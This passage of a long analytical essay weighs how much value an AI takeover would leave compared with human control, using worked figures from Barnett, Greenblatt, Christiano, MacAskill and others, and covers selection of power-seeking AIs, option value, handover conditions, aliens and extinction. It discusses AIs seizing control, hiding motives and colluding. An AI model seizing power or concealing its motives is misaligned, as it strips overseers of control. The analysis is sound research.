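Barnett's conclusion holds in the first row but largely fails in the second. If the share were 3.1 percent, the figure he cited to show how little people give away, v/h would be about 25 percent. The 3.1 percent figure probably overstates the relevant kind of altruism today, since few gifts and donations aim to create as many good lives as possible.

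Greenblatt gave reasons to expect a larger share in the long run. Humans who live for millions of years and become much more intelligent may reflect on what they want. The richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they say is altruism. Altruists could also buy resources from people who have no use for them. In his example, 10 percent of wealth belongs to people who want vast amounts of computation for moral reasons, and 90 percent to people competing for status. The status seekers might bid for scarce land on Earth or the most attractive stars, which would leave computation cheap. If they spent a fifth of their wealth on computation and the altruists spent all of theirs, the altruists would get 10/28 of it, or 36 percent. With the same by-product value as before, v/h would be about 3 percent.

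Greenblatt thinks thoughtful humans would converge to a considerable degree after long reflection, on views somewhat like his own. Barnett has much less faith in moral reflection and expects the future to look more like the past. Both are making predictions about people with abilities and lifespans nobody has ever had, so there is little evidence to decide between them. But Greenblatt's argument has the advantage of requiring only that a few percent of resources end up serving altruistic ends, not that most people become altruists.

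Barnett answered that pleasure is no less valuable for having a selfish cause. If an AI gives itself an extremely intense good experience, he argued, a utilitarian should value that as much as the same experience in a being created out of kindness. He also clarified that he wasn't claiming most value would come from the AIs that do the work. He thought consumption itself could be valuable, and he saw little difference between human and AI consumption. In the terms used here, he is disputing that ordinary consumption is worth only 0.01 per unit. If it were worth 0.5, v/h would be 99 percent when humans devote 1 percent of resources to deliberate value, and 83 percent when they devote 20 percent.

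Greenblatt replied that selfish consumers would create far too few beings, and that ten billion people are probably a very inefficient way to turn the resources of space into value. If ten billion people each had a life a billion times better than an ordinary one, the total would equal 10¹⁹ ordinary lives a century, whereas Bostrom thought the Virgo Supercluster could support 10³⁸. Selfish consumption by humans would therefore be worth vastly less than even 0.01 per unit unless it involved creating many other minds.

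A population of selfish AIs that copied themselves freely could avoid this problem, so by-product value might be higher after a takeover than under human control. If by-product value were 0.05 for AIs and 0.01 for humans, a takeover would be about two and a half times as good as human control if humans devoted 1 percent of resources to deliberate value, but only 24 percent as good if they devoted 20 percent. Greenblatt doubted that AIs would be selfish in this way, because he expected current training methods to produce AIs that want to bring about certain outcomes and have no particular preference about their own experiences.

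The table also assumes that AIs would never create well-being on purpose, which is unfair to them. If AIs devoted 5 percent of resources to creating well-being and humans devoted 20 percent, v/h would be about 29 percent. If both devoted 20 percent, the ratio would be 100 percent again. Greenblatt similarly thought that selfishness would lower the value of human and AI futures about equally, so it would mostly cancel out. That leaves a comparison between altruistic humans and whatever altruistic AIs there are.

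The two groups might also disagree about what is good. Greenblatt suggested that when two agents each try to create the best experiences, one may easily produce 100 times less value, by the other's standards, per unit of computation. An AI civilization that devoted everything to its own idea of a good life might then score only 0.01. Human altruists could disagree with each other in the same way, so this lowers v/h only if they tend to disagree less with each other than with AIs.

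### Uncertainty and neutrality

Barnett concludes that alignment might be good or bad for a total utilitarian, with no strong reason to think either more likely. That doesn't make alignment neutral, because more may be at stake in one case than in the other. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that humans would devote 20 percent of resources to deliberate value and AIs none, so that value is 0.208 under human control (h) and 0.01 under AI control (v). Otherwise, all value would be a by-product, and h would be 0.01 and v 0.02. Takeover is better half the time, but the average v is 0.015 and the average h is 0.109, so v/h is only about 14 percent.

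Alignment would be closer to neutral if AIs were about as likely as humans to create well-being on purpose. Barnett thinks this is plausible. In the discussion, he put the chance that alignment work is harmful by utilitarian standards at more than 30 percent, and perhaps more than 40. He also said that a critic who was 60 percent confident that humans would be more utilitarian than unaligned AIs would be in line with what he had written. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that only humans would devote 20 percent of resources to deliberate value, and a 40 percent chance that only AIs would. If by-product value is 0.01 in every case, v/h is 69 percent. Alignment then keeps 31 percent of its worth, so it would still rank above a runner-up that it had led by a factor of five, but not one that it had led by a factor of two.

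In 2025 Barnett defended a narrower claim. He accepted that someone could build a consistent utilitarian case for human control, but said that people seldom did so and often relied on an unstated preference for the human species. He compared a takeover to each generation dying and leaving the world to the next, whose values are also unknown. Since an AI civilization might be much better or much worse than a human one, he recommended suspending judgment. One critic objected that it is itself a strong claim to say the two would have comparable value, and that calling doubters speciesist doesn't shift the burden of proof onto them. Shah had already answered the comparison with generations, saying he expected to share more values with future humans than with unaligned AIs because he shares more background with those humans.

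Suspending judgment doesn't help much in dividing a budget, because any division implies some view about v/h. Greenblatt granted that the published arguments for human control were fairly weak, but he still offered a guess. Compared with a future that followed his own values after reflection, he guessed that control by other humans would lose a factor of 5 to 20, and control by unaligned AI a factor of 20 to 100. At the optimistic ends of these ranges, h is 0.2 and v is 0.05, which makes v/h 25 percent. At the pessimistic ends, they are 0.05 and 0.01, which makes it 20 percent. So even on the guesses of Barnett's main critic, alignment would lose a fifth to a quarter of its value.

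## Two reasons a high average may mislead

Much of Barnett's case for a high residual value concerns the AIs that companies are likely to build, but residual value depends on the smaller group of AIs that take control. Even if most AIs are decent, takeovers may come mostly from the worst ones.

Even if the average is correct, it also leaves out the option to change course. Humans who keep control can still hand it to AIs a century or a millennium later, but humans who have lost control can't take it back. If people would use that option well, human control is worth more than a comparison of human and AI values would suggest.

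### Which AIs take over

Suppose 70 percent of the systems that companies might build have decent values. Any of them would leave a future worth 0.8h if it gained control, but they take over only 2 percent of the time. The other 30 percent have bad values, would leave 0.05h, and take over 30 percent of the time. The average over all systems is

0.7 × 0.8h + 0.3 × 0.05h = 0.575h

The probability of a takeover by a decent system is 0.7 × 0.02, or 0.014, and the probability of one by a bad system is 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.09. Bad systems therefore account for 87 percent of takeovers, and the average value of the future given a takeover is

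(0.014 × 0.8h + 0.09 × 0.05h) / 0.104 ≈ 0.15h

Someone who used the average over all systems would conclude that alignment is worth 42.5 percent of what it would be worth if takeovers left nothing of value. The correct figure is 85 percent. If alignment started out worth twice as much as the runner-up, this mistake would wrongly rank it below the runner-up.

The size of the correction depends on how much more often bad systems take over than decent ones:

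| Takeover rate of bad systems relative to decent ones | v/h |
|---|---|
| Equal | 58% |
| 3 times as high | 38% |
| 15 times as high | 15% |
| 100 times as high | 7% |

In this example, v/h can't fall below 5 percent, because the bad systems still leave that much value. If even the worst AIs would leave half the value of a human-controlled future, selection couldn't bring v/h below 50 percent.

An AI with bad values is probably more likely to take over. An AI that cares about people has a reason not to override them that an indifferent AI lacks. A takeover also shows that developers failed to make the AI unwilling to seize control, so they may have failed at other things too.

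But the link could be weaker than in the example. Control is useful for almost any goal, including good ones, so an AI might learn kindness from its training without learning to defer to anyone. It might even take over because of its good values, for instance to stop a war it expected humans to start. If willingness to seize power were unrelated to an AI's other values, the first row of the table would apply and the plain average would be correct.

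In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned AIs to generally integrate into society and argue for legal rights instead of trying to overthrow institutions by force. With legal personhood, they could take jobs, acquire property and trade with humans, who would also benefit. If he is right, ruthlessness might not help AIs gain influence, because people would prefer to hire and trade with AIs they trust.

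This probably wouldn't be a takeover in the sense used here, though. If people willingly gave AIs rights and the AIs came to own most things, the AIs wouldn't have gained control against their makers' wishes. So even if Barnett's law-abiding AIs built an excellent civilization, we might learn little about v from it. The case would be closer to a takeover if people later regretted the arrangement and couldn't undo it. The AIs in charge would then be those that had done best commercially. Selection for commercial success is milder than selection for seizing power, but it still isn't a test of good values.

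### Rough numbers from a LessWrong thread

Eric Neyman asked readers of the forum LessWrong in 2024 whether a world with aligned AI would be better, by their own values, than one with unaligned AI (*Eric Neyman's Shortform*). He thought that people who work on alignment, himself included, hadn't considered this enough.

The most detailed reply, apparently by Greenblatt, made the point about selection. Its author wrote that the relevant comparison is between humans, or successors they pick, and AIs that gain most of the power. He said that knowing an AI had gained power changed his view of its plausible values, since humans had evidently failed to give it values that would stop it from seizing control.

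He then guessed at the size of the difference. Compared with a future guided by his own values after reflection, he thought control by other humans would lose about a third of the value, and control by AIs would keep about a ninth. That makes h two-thirds and v one-ninth, so

v/h = (1/9) / (2/3) = 1/6

On these numbers, alignment keeps about 83 percent of its worth, close to the figure in the worked example. But he called the numbers "incredibly unconfident", and his wording is ambiguous. He may have meant that human control would keep a third of the value rather than lose a third, which would make the ratio one-third and leave alignment with 67 percent of its worth.

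His fractions leave out acausal trade, in which civilizations that can't communicate cooperate by predicting one another's choices. He thought this might account for half the value of a future under AI control. Including it would raise v, but humans could trade this way too, so h would also rise. The ratio could therefore move in either direction.

His zero point matters more. He thought a misaligned AI in control would probably be somewhat worse than no spacefaring civilization from Earth, because aliens might otherwise use the same resources. He still thought it would be considerably better than nobody ever making much use of them. The figure of one-ninth therefore makes sense only if zero means the resources go to waste. If zero meant extinction instead, his v would be slightly negative, and preventing a takeover would be worth slightly more than if takeovers left no value.

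Even an accurate average over takeovers may be the wrong number for judging a particular project, because different projects prevent different takeovers. In the worked example, stopping a takeover gains 0.95h if the system is bad but only 0.2h if it is decent. Suppose a safety technique works mainly on systems with nearly the right values, because those are the easiest to correct. It could prevent many takeovers and still do less good than a security measure that prevented a quarter as many, all of them by bad systems.

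### The matching correction to human-controlled value

The value of a human-controlled future needs a similar correction. Alignment work matters only in worlds that were heading for a takeover, and those are more likely to be badly run. In MacAskill's example of a well-run and a badly run world, the correction lowers the value of the saved future from 0.10 to 0.019.

MacAskill adds that a world where someone has just averted a catastrophe probably faces a high risk every year. If the badly run world, with its 38 percent risk, faces the same risk twice more after the first rescue, its chance of getting through both is about 38 percent (0.62 × 0.62). The first rescue then achieves only about 38 percent of what it would in a world with no further danger. A well-run world with a 2 percent risk each time would have a 96 percent chance of getting through both. He also mentions that worlds with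 a high risk of catastrophe may have a high risk of threats and astronomical suffering, in which case the future after a rescue could, on some moral views, be worse than extinction.

AIs that take over are probably worse than average, which lowers v and makes alignment more valuable. But the worlds that alignment saves are probably also worse than average, which lowers h and makes alignment less valuable. To see how much these corrections matter, we can use MacAskill's plain average of 0.10 for h and set v with the percentages from the worked example, assuming for now that v is the same in well-run and badly run worlds.

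| Correction made | v | h | v/h | Gain from preventing a takeover (h − v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0575 | 0.100 | 58% | 0.0425 |
| For which AIs take over | 0.0151 | 0.100 | 15% | 0.0849 |
| For which worlds are at risk | 0.0575 | 0.019 | 303% | −0.0385 |
| Both | 0.0151 | 0.019 | 79% | 0.0039 |

Correcting only v makes alignment look twice as valuable as the plain averages suggest, while correcting only h makes a takeover look three times as good as human control. With both corrections, alignment is still worthwhile, but the gain is less than a tenth of what the plain averages imply.

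The last row is probably too pessimistic about alignment, because v is unlikely to be the same in both worlds. Careless companies and weak governments would tend to produce both worse human futures and AIs with worse values. If v were always 15 percent of h, the corrected ratio would stay at 15 percent and the gain would be about 0.016. Alignment would then compare well with efforts to prevent extinction in the same badly run worlds, but preventing a takeover would still add only about a fifth as much value as it would if h were 0.10.

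How closely v follows h depends on what is wrong with the world. Reckless AI development lowers both. A corrupt government might ruin the human future without affecting what AIs learn in training, in which case h would fall and v would stay the same. Neither correction is reliable without some view of what is wrong with the world, and there seems to be little evidence about that.

### The choice to hand over later

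Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more. Christiano thought this was the basic reason to prefer aligned AI, even for someone who believed some unaligned AIs would make good successors.

Christiano counted an AI as a good successor only if he would rather put it in charge than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, such an AI would leave at least 90 percent of the value that an aligned one would. Even if people knew how to build an AI that probably met this standard, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned one, which would let people keep thinking before they did anything irreversible.

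His uncertainty helps explain this. He said that, if forced to guess, he would estimate that AIs flourishing on their own terms could recover 25 percent of the expected value that people lose by building unaligned AI. He added that more thought could lower his estimate to zero or raise it above 90 percent. When the plausible range is that wide, learning more before making a permanent choice is worth a lot.

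Suppose a future that humans run themselves is worth 0.4, and an AI civilization is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or nothing. The AI civilization is also worth 0.4 on average, so if nobody could ever change who was in charge, a takeover would cost nothing in expectation. Now suppose that humans keep control while they find out which kind of AI they have. If they hand over to a good AI and refuse to hand over to a bad one, the expected value of human control is

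0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

The residual ratio falls from 100 percent to 67 percent, and alignment regains a third of its worth.

This assumes that people choose perfectly. Let r be the chance that they hand over if the AI is good, and e the chance that they hand over if it is bad. Then

h = 0.4 + 0.2(r − e)

If r is 30 percent and e is 10 percent, h is only 0.44 and alignment regains 9 percent of its worth. If people are as likely to hand over to a bad AI as to a good one, the option to hand over is worth nothing. The option does harm if bad AIs are better at persuading people, which could happen if companies train AIs to seem sympathetic.

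The option is therefore worth much only if the people in control ask whether AIs would do better, can tell good AIs from bad ones, and act on the answer even when that means giving up power. They must also not have already ruled out giving AIs power, for example by setting up a permanent world government that forbids AIs to hold office.

A takeover favors AIs that are able and willing to seize power, but people who hand over control voluntarily can look for other qualities and test for them. Someone who expects AI civilizations to be good on average might therefore expect a considerably better one after a careful handover than after a takeover.

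As defined here, h already includes option value because it covers futures run by successors that humans choose. An estimate of how well humans would manage the galaxies if they never gave up control omits option value. Adding option value to an estimate that already covers chosen successors counts it twice.

### Barnett's reply

In the discussion of Barnett's 2024 essay, a reader argued that even a total utilitarian who thinks alignment is otherwise neutral should support it for its option value. If it turned out to be good for AIs to spread through the universe with values that don't look human, people could still let that happen.

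Barnett replied that this view gives human values an arbitrary priority. Later humans or AIs will replace the present generation in any case, he said, and developing AI might let people live much longer and give their own generation's values more power. He therefore argued that delaying AI is not neutral, and that it looks like keeping options open only to someone who already thinks human values are special.

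He is right that the argument needs some confidence in the people who will decide. Greenblatt similarly said in the discussion that, from any one person's perspective, human control preserves option value only if whoever holds the resources will see things similarly and choose reasonably. If humans would spend nearly everything on their own consumption, as Barnett expects, r is close to zero and so is option value.

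But this confidence needn't come from attachment to the human species. Someone who cares only about total well-being could want to delay the decision about successors until people have learned which minds are conscious and what makes their lives go well. On that view, whether humans should decide depends on whether they are likely to decide better than an AI that took over. That is a factual question, although people with different values will judge the results differently.

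A takeover might not end the search for better values, because an AI in lasting control could keep revising its views and might reach a better answer than humans would. This possibility belongs in v, and how much it adds depends on how quickly an AI with unfamiliar values would make them permanent. Humans in control might also end the search by making their own values permanent too soon.

Estimates of how well humans would use the time vary widely. In the LessWrong reply with the figures of one-third and one-ninth, the writer expects that if humans keep control, probably more than half of the computing resources beyond the galaxy will serve the results of careful, altruistic reflection. Neyman was less optimistic in a later post, giving a 20 percent chance of an extremely good future if there is no takeover.

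### An advocate of AI rule who wants alignment first

Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian blogger, wrote *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) as a visiting scholar at Forethought. The essay argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI and makes alignment the first condition for doing so. If preferring human control were only a bias toward one's own species, people who want AIs to run the world should have little use for that condition.

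He expects AIs to become wiser and more virtuous than humans, and better at making hard decisions quickly. The AIs he wants in charge would study moral questions and change their aims in response to good arguments. He would find it frightening if AIs locked in the moral beliefs of people alive today.

He illustrates the stakes with population ethics. Total utilitarianism counts adding any life worth living as an improvement, while critical-level theories hold that adding a life is good only if its well-being exceeds some threshold. If the most efficient way to produce well-being is to create enormous numbers of barely happy beings, a future that was ideal on a critical-level theory might have only about 1 percent of the possible value on the total view. A future that was ideal on the total view might be actively bad on a critical-level theory. Philosophers who specialize in these questions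 haven't agreed on the answers, and he doubts that the public will solve them.

He compares three kinds of future. In the best, powerful agents optimize the world for the right values. In the next best, they follow a compromise among reasonable moral views. In the third, nobody steers the world by any particular moral values, which he considers the likely result if humans never hand over control. He guesses that the compromise is worth less than 10 percent of the best future, and the unguided world less than 10 percent of the compromise. He thinks superintelligent AIs that reflect well would probably achieve the best future if there are objective moral truths, and the compromise if there aren't.

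Someone who believes this may still have reason to fear a takeover. Bentham's Bulldog says that misaligned AIs would have alien values and that giving them control of the world would be extremely bad. Before a handover, he wants strong evidence that AIs aren't hiding other motives. This could come from consistent good behavior in important situations where they could misbehave, or from research that lets people read an AI's motives from its inner workings.

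His other conditions are about competence and openness to correction. The AIs should be good at philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge. Their preferences should change only for good reasons, and they should not want to lock in their current values. They should be vastly more intelligent than humans before they make most decisions. They should also first do well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company, and then go through a period in which humans make the important decisions mostly in consultation with them.

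Few AIs that took over would have passed such tests. He would waive the requirement for alignment if the alternative to handing over were worse. He also thinks people could probably verify alignment fairly soon after advanced AI arrives, and certainly within 500 years, if they were still alive. For a total utilitarian, a 500-year wait would reduce the total value by only 0.00005 percent if value built up evenly over a billion years. Human mistakes in the meantime might reduce it more, since he fears people will be too slow to make the decisions that rapid technological change requires.

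His guesses show how much option value could matter. Take the upper ends of his ranges, so that the best future is worth 1, the compromise 0.1 and the unguided world 0.01. Suppose also that a takeover by misaligned AI leaves 0.01, which is generous given how bad he thinks it would be. If humans either hand over well or leave the world unguided, the residual ratio is:

| Chance that humans hand over well | v/h if handover leads to the compromise | v/h if handover leads to the best future |
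|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |

In the top row, alignment has no long-run value. With a 10 percent chance of a good handover, it retains 47 percent of its value if humans hand over to the compromise and 91 percent if they hand over to the best future. The chance of that handover accounts for about the same shares of the value of human control.

Bentham's Bulldog rejects the argument that human control is safer because a handover is irreversible. He says AIs could hold power for a while and then return it, just as people could hold it and later pass it to AIs, and that humans have kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods. He recommends that an early handover include a legal way for humans to take back control, such as a constitutional convention. This answer is reasonable if people have chosen AIs that would honor the arrangement, but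 it doesn't apply to a takeover, in which the AI's control is lasting and nobody has negotiated terms.

His case is weakest on whether humans would ever manage a good handover. He points out that people who decide eating meat is wrong rarely change their behavior, and he expects them to ignore AIs that tell them to take the suffering of wild animals or digital minds seriously. If a good handover depended on humans following moral advice, the top row of the table might be close to the truth.

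He suggests several other ways it could happen. Societies might give political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they would make nearly all decisions. Rival groups, each convinced that it is right, might agree to let AIs settle their disagreement. Humans might keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, and let AIs decide what to do with distant galaxies that few people care about.

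These routes require less altruism, but they give less assurance that the right AIs would end up in charge. Digital minds might win votes because there are many of them, even if they aren't wise. He also worries that amoral, profit-maximizing AIs could come to control most of the world's resources. He proposes that governments require leading models from different companies to agree on a plan before they hand over power, with human and AI investigators checking for collusion.

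He is also wary of measures that keep AIs out of government in the short term, because they make an eventual handover less likely. A temporary limit could give people time to test the AIs, but a permanent ban on AI rule would leave only the top row of the table, where preventing a takeover gains nothing in the long run.

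## Compared with extinction that leaves no successor

A virus engineered to kill everyone and an AI that kills everyone would be equally bad for the people alive at the time, but only the AI would leave behind a civilization, worth v on average. Someone who cares mainly about the long run therefore has to evaluate the two risks separately.

In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online discussion hosted by Toby Tremlett (2025), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic may be the main way intelligent life from Earth could end. Another participant noted that the pandemic would have to come before anyone had built self-sufficient AIs. Once AIs can run their own power stations and chip factories, a virus that killed every human would leave the AIs in charge. Those AIs wouldn't have needed to seize power, so they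 might have better values than AIs that take over by force, and the future they made could be worth more than v.

### Residual value counts twice

A higher v lowers the gain from preventing takeover, h − v, but raises the gain from preventing extinction, because the people saved may later lose control to AI. If that happens with probability p, saving them is worth

(1 − p)h + pv

Suppose p is 0.9. If takeovers leave nothing of value, preventing extinction gains only 0.1h, since humanity would probably lose everything soon afterwards. If v is 0.5h, preventing extinction gains 0.55h, while the gain from preventing takeover falls from h to 0.5h. A percentage point of takeover risk matters ten times as much as a percentage point of extinction risk in the first case, and slightly less in the second.

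Christiano's factor of two counts only the fall in the value of alignment, but the gain from preventing extinction also rises. If the probability of takeover, p, is 0.1, that gain rises only from 0.9h to 0.95h, and the comparison shifts by a factor of 2.1, close to Christiano's figure. If p is 0.9, the gain rises from 0.1h to 0.55h, and the comparison shifts by a factor of 11. The more likely someone thinks takeover is, the more reason they have to care how much value it would leave.

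A percentage point off either risk is worth the same when v/h = p/(1 + p), which is 9 percent if p is 0.1, 23 percent if p is 0.3 and 47 percent if p is 0.9. Applied to a unit of effort, the same reasoning lowers the residual ratios at which alignment loses its lead:

| Alignment's lead at v = 0 (k) | Runner-up unaffected by v | Runner-up prevents extinction, p = 30% | Runner-up prevents extinction, p = 90% |
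|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 5 | 80% | 74% | 29% |
| 10 | 90% | 86% | 47% |

### Another species on Earth

The comparison so far assumes that nothing replaces humanity after extinction. MacAskill considers it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilization if only humans died out, since Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If he is right, a pandemic that killed all humans but spared other animals would destroy less value than it seems to.

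Let s be the chance of such a replacement, and suppose the new civilization does as well as humans would and runs the same risk of losing control to AI. The gain from preventing the pandemic shrinks to (1 − s) times its earlier value. With s = 0.6, p = 0.9 and v = 0.5h, the gain falls from 0.55h to 0.22h. The gain from preventing a takeover stays at 0.5h, because an AI with lasting control could stop any later species from building a rival civilization. Alignment is again worth more than twice as much per percentage point as preventing the pandemic.

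Mogensen doubts that evolution would repeat itself in this way. He finds it reasonably plausible that evolution doesn't tend to produce cultures that accumulate technology over generations, as human culture does. If he is right, s is small and 0.55h is about right. Humans are the only known case, so there isn't much evidence either way. The chance of replacement also depends on which other species die. Evolution would have much further to go after a catastrophe that killed most mammals than after a virus that infected only humans and left the other primates alive.

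### Aliens and the resources left behind

Aliens could also take humanity's place. An older forum thread, *Alien colonization of Earth's impact*, gives an example with one advanced civilization for every 100 galaxies, each also able to reach its neighbors' galaxies. If a biological disaster ends intelligent life on Earth, a neighboring civilization could settle our 100 galaxies and do something worthwhile with them. An AI that had taken over Earth would probably have settled them already, and it would have little reason to share.

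MacAskill offers assumptions for calculating the effect. Without Earth's civilization, aliens would use a fraction A of the resources it would have used. If both exist, they split the contested resources evenly. Aliens use resources as well as we would, on average, and value is proportional to resources. For this comparison, let h be the value of all these resources in human hands and v their value in AI hands, with unused resources worth zero. Suppose, for now, that people saved from extinction keep control.

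| Event | Who uses the resources | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | Humans 1 − A/2, aliens A/2 | h |
| AI takes over | AI 1 − A/2, aliens A/2 | (1 − A/2)v + (A/2)h |
| Extinction | Aliens A, nobody 1 − A | Ah |

Preventing extinction gains h − Ah, or (1 − A)h. Preventing takeover gains (1 − A/2)(h − v). Dividing the gain from preventing takeover by the gain from preventing extinction gives

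(1 − v/h) × (1 − A/2)/(1 − A)

MacAskill doesn't take this step. His formula for the value of a human future also subtracts only A/2 of that value, to account for the resources that aliens lose to humans. It leaves out the equal amount that humans lose to aliens, so it understates how much aliens reduce the importance of human survival.

The factor 1 − v/h is the usual discount on alignment. The other factor is 1 when there are no aliens and grows with A:

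| A | Preventing takeover relative to preventing extinction, if v = 0 | v/h at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 82% |

MacAskill thinks the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe is perhaps about 50%. If they would use everything whenever they came, A is 0.5. Preventing takeover is then worth more than preventing extinction unless takeovers leave at least a third of the value of human control.

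A commenter in the older thread had already made a similar calculation. Using figures of 70 and 30 percent from a study of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no aliens, the commenter concluded that preventing a worthless AI would be about three times as good as preventing extinction. This fits a case in which aliens would eventually take 70 percent of the space that Earth's civilization would have settled, and 30 percent would stay empty. The commenter assumed that whoever settles a region first can defend it, so an AI would keep everything it reached first. The ratio is then (1 − v/h)/(1 − A), or 3.3 with v at 0, compared with 2.2 under an even split. The two causes tie at a residual ratio of 70 percent if the first settlers keep everything and 54 percent if they have to share, so a guess about warfare between star systems can move the break-even point by 16 percentage points.

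*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the first in a series of forum posts, considers the extreme case. It hypothesizes that spacefaring civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity creates one, and that humanity's would produce about as much value as the others. It suggests that if both hypotheses are true, people concerned with the long run should shift from preventing extinction towards making sure that any spacefaring civilization humanity creates is aligned. This is consistent with the formulas, in which the gain from preventing extinction approaches zero as A approaches 1, while the gain from preventing takeover approaches half of h − v.

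### When takeover is worse than extinction

If A is 0.5, aliens produce 0.5h after extinction. If a worthless AI spreads through space instead, it takes half the resources the aliens would have used, so they produce only 0.25h. MacAskill therefore describes the effect of such an AI on the universe as very negative, not close to zero. Relative to extinction, this takeover is worth −0.25h and human control is worth 0.5h.

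An AI could have this effect even if it spared humanity. Greenblatt gave an example in a comment on *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025), which announced a debate about extinction. The AIs in his example keep most humans alive, partly out of slight kindness, but displace aliens who had about an even chance of settling most of the region and whose preferences are much closer to ours.

These results require an AI that expands, and some AIs might not. One participant in the older thread thought that many AI catastrophes would leave room for alien civilizations, and warned against being more than 90 percent confident about any feature of the world after such a catastrophe. An AI that killed everyone and then broke down would take nothing from aliens, so it would be no worse than a pandemic that killed everyone. If half of all worthless takeovers ended that way, the ratio at A = 0.5 would fall from 1.5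 to 1.25.

Leaving resources to aliens also matters only if they would produce something of value with them. In support of this, the thread argues that humans enjoy things like play and learning because these helped their ancestors survive, and that evolution may have shaped aliens in the same way. It calls this weak evidence, which seems fair. If aliens used resources only half as well as humans, the ratio would be 1.2, and if they produced nothing of value, it would be 1.

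Their own AI matters too. Suppose humans have a 90 percent chance of losing control to a worthless AI, while aliens run no such risk. With A at 0.5, saving humanity from a pandemic then has an expected value of

0.1h + 0.9 × 0.25h − 0.5h = −0.175h

On these assumptions, the long-run future would be better if humans died out and left space to the aliens. But it is hard to see why aliens would nearly always avoid a mistake that humans nearly always make. MacAskill's assumption that both use resources equally well on average suggests that both face similar dangers. If aliens are as likely as humans to lose their resources to AI, preventing extinction gains (1 − A)((1 − p)h + pv), which is positive whenever the human future is worth having.

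The full comparison then combines the effects of aliens and of later takeovers. The last two columns show how much a percentage point of takeover risk matters relative to a percentage point of extinction risk:

| p | v/h | No aliens | A = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 25% | 0.97 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0% | 10 | 15 |
| 90% | 25% | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.91 | 1.4 |

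When the possibility of aliens is included, a residual ratio of 25 percent no longer makes preventing extinction a higher priority than alignment in either case. At 50 percent, preventing extinction is a slightly higher priority for someone who thinks takeover is fairly unlikely, but still a lower one for someone who expects it.

### How much extinction risk there is to remove

A percentage point is a large amount of extinction risk. In the symposium, Fin Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth, including AI, will die out this century at much less than 1 percent. He struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI survivors and thought other causes, such as asteroids, were unlikely. MacAskill answered that the relevant event is passing a point of no return, after which technologically capable life never evolves again and everything on Earth dies within about a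 billion years. He put the chance of passing that point this century at 1 to 5 percent.

Cutting each risk by the same proportion is probably a fairer comparison than cutting each by one percentage point. Suppose extinction has a probability of 1 percent and takeover, if humanity survives, has a probability of 30 percent. Leaving aliens aside, cutting takeover risk by a tenth is worth about 42 times as much as cutting extinction risk by a tenth if v is 0, and about 17 times as much if v is half of h. If the probability of extinction is 5 percent, these ratios fall to about 8 and 3. In these examples, residual value roughly halves alignment's advantage but does not remove it.

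Preventing extinction could still be the better use of the next dollar if cutting that risk by a given proportion costs much less than cutting takeover risk by the same proportion. MacAskill points out that a single company, foundation or country can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or pay for ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs. But he says much the same of AI, since one actor can also pay for alignment research. For a funder who puts v/h at 50 percent and extinction risk at 1 percent, pandemic work is the better use only if its proportional cut costs less than a seventeenth as much.

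### The debate week of March 2025

From 17 to 23 March 2025, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum debated a related question, whether it is better, on the margin, to work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". "On the margin" meant the best use of the next talented person or funder. The rules defined "we" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, so an AI civilization could count as survivors. Tremlett confirmed that a future in which conscious AIs live good lives after killing every human would not count as extinction.

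Under this definition, most alignment work counts as improving futures where "we" survive rather than preventing extinction, which many people wouldn't expect. In the voters' comments collected in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that the existential risk from AI is "almost all about increasing the value of futures where 'we' survive", even if every human dies. He thought the literal extinction of intelligent life from Earth was mainly a danger of future wars. He therefore disagreed with the statement even though he thought AI risk deserved the most attention, and at least one reader thought he had voted the wrong way by accident.

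Barnett also rejected the statement. He saw very few plausible ways for all intelligent life from Earth, including AIs, to die out within a century, and preferred to work on a good transition to artificial life. His position sounds like Cotton-Barratt's, but the two may want quite different things, since Barnett has argued that a future under unaligned AI might be about as good as one under human control. People could therefore vote to disagree because they think takeover is the worst danger or because they think it is hardly a danger at all.

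Forum users placed themselves on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and *Best of*, a roundup of the week, shows the final vote as an image. Percentages for each side would be hard to interpret, because people were answering different questions. William Kiely said the definition of "we" completely changed the statement's ordinary meaning, so he ignored the definition and voted in fairly strong agreement. Greg Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a pause in AI development, expected AI to wipe out humanity soon and thought the AIs left behind would not matter morally, so he saw takeover and extinction as the same event. Tejas Subramaniam stayed near the middle, mainly because he thought much of the risk from AI was that it would disempower people without killing all of them.

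Tremlett considered changing the definition during the week, so that AIs would count as survivors only if they were conscious or otherwise mattered morally. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagreed about ethics would then also disagree about what counted as extinction. He asked what would happen if some component of an otherwise worthless AI system had slight moral value. A definition has to count that world as either extinction or survival, although its residual value might be 0.001 or 0.1. He preferred four categories that MacAskill had proposed: having a future at all, making human control more likely, improving human-controlled futures and improving AI-controlled ones. Unlike the debate statement, these categories separate alignment from both pandemic prevention and work to improve human-controlled futures.

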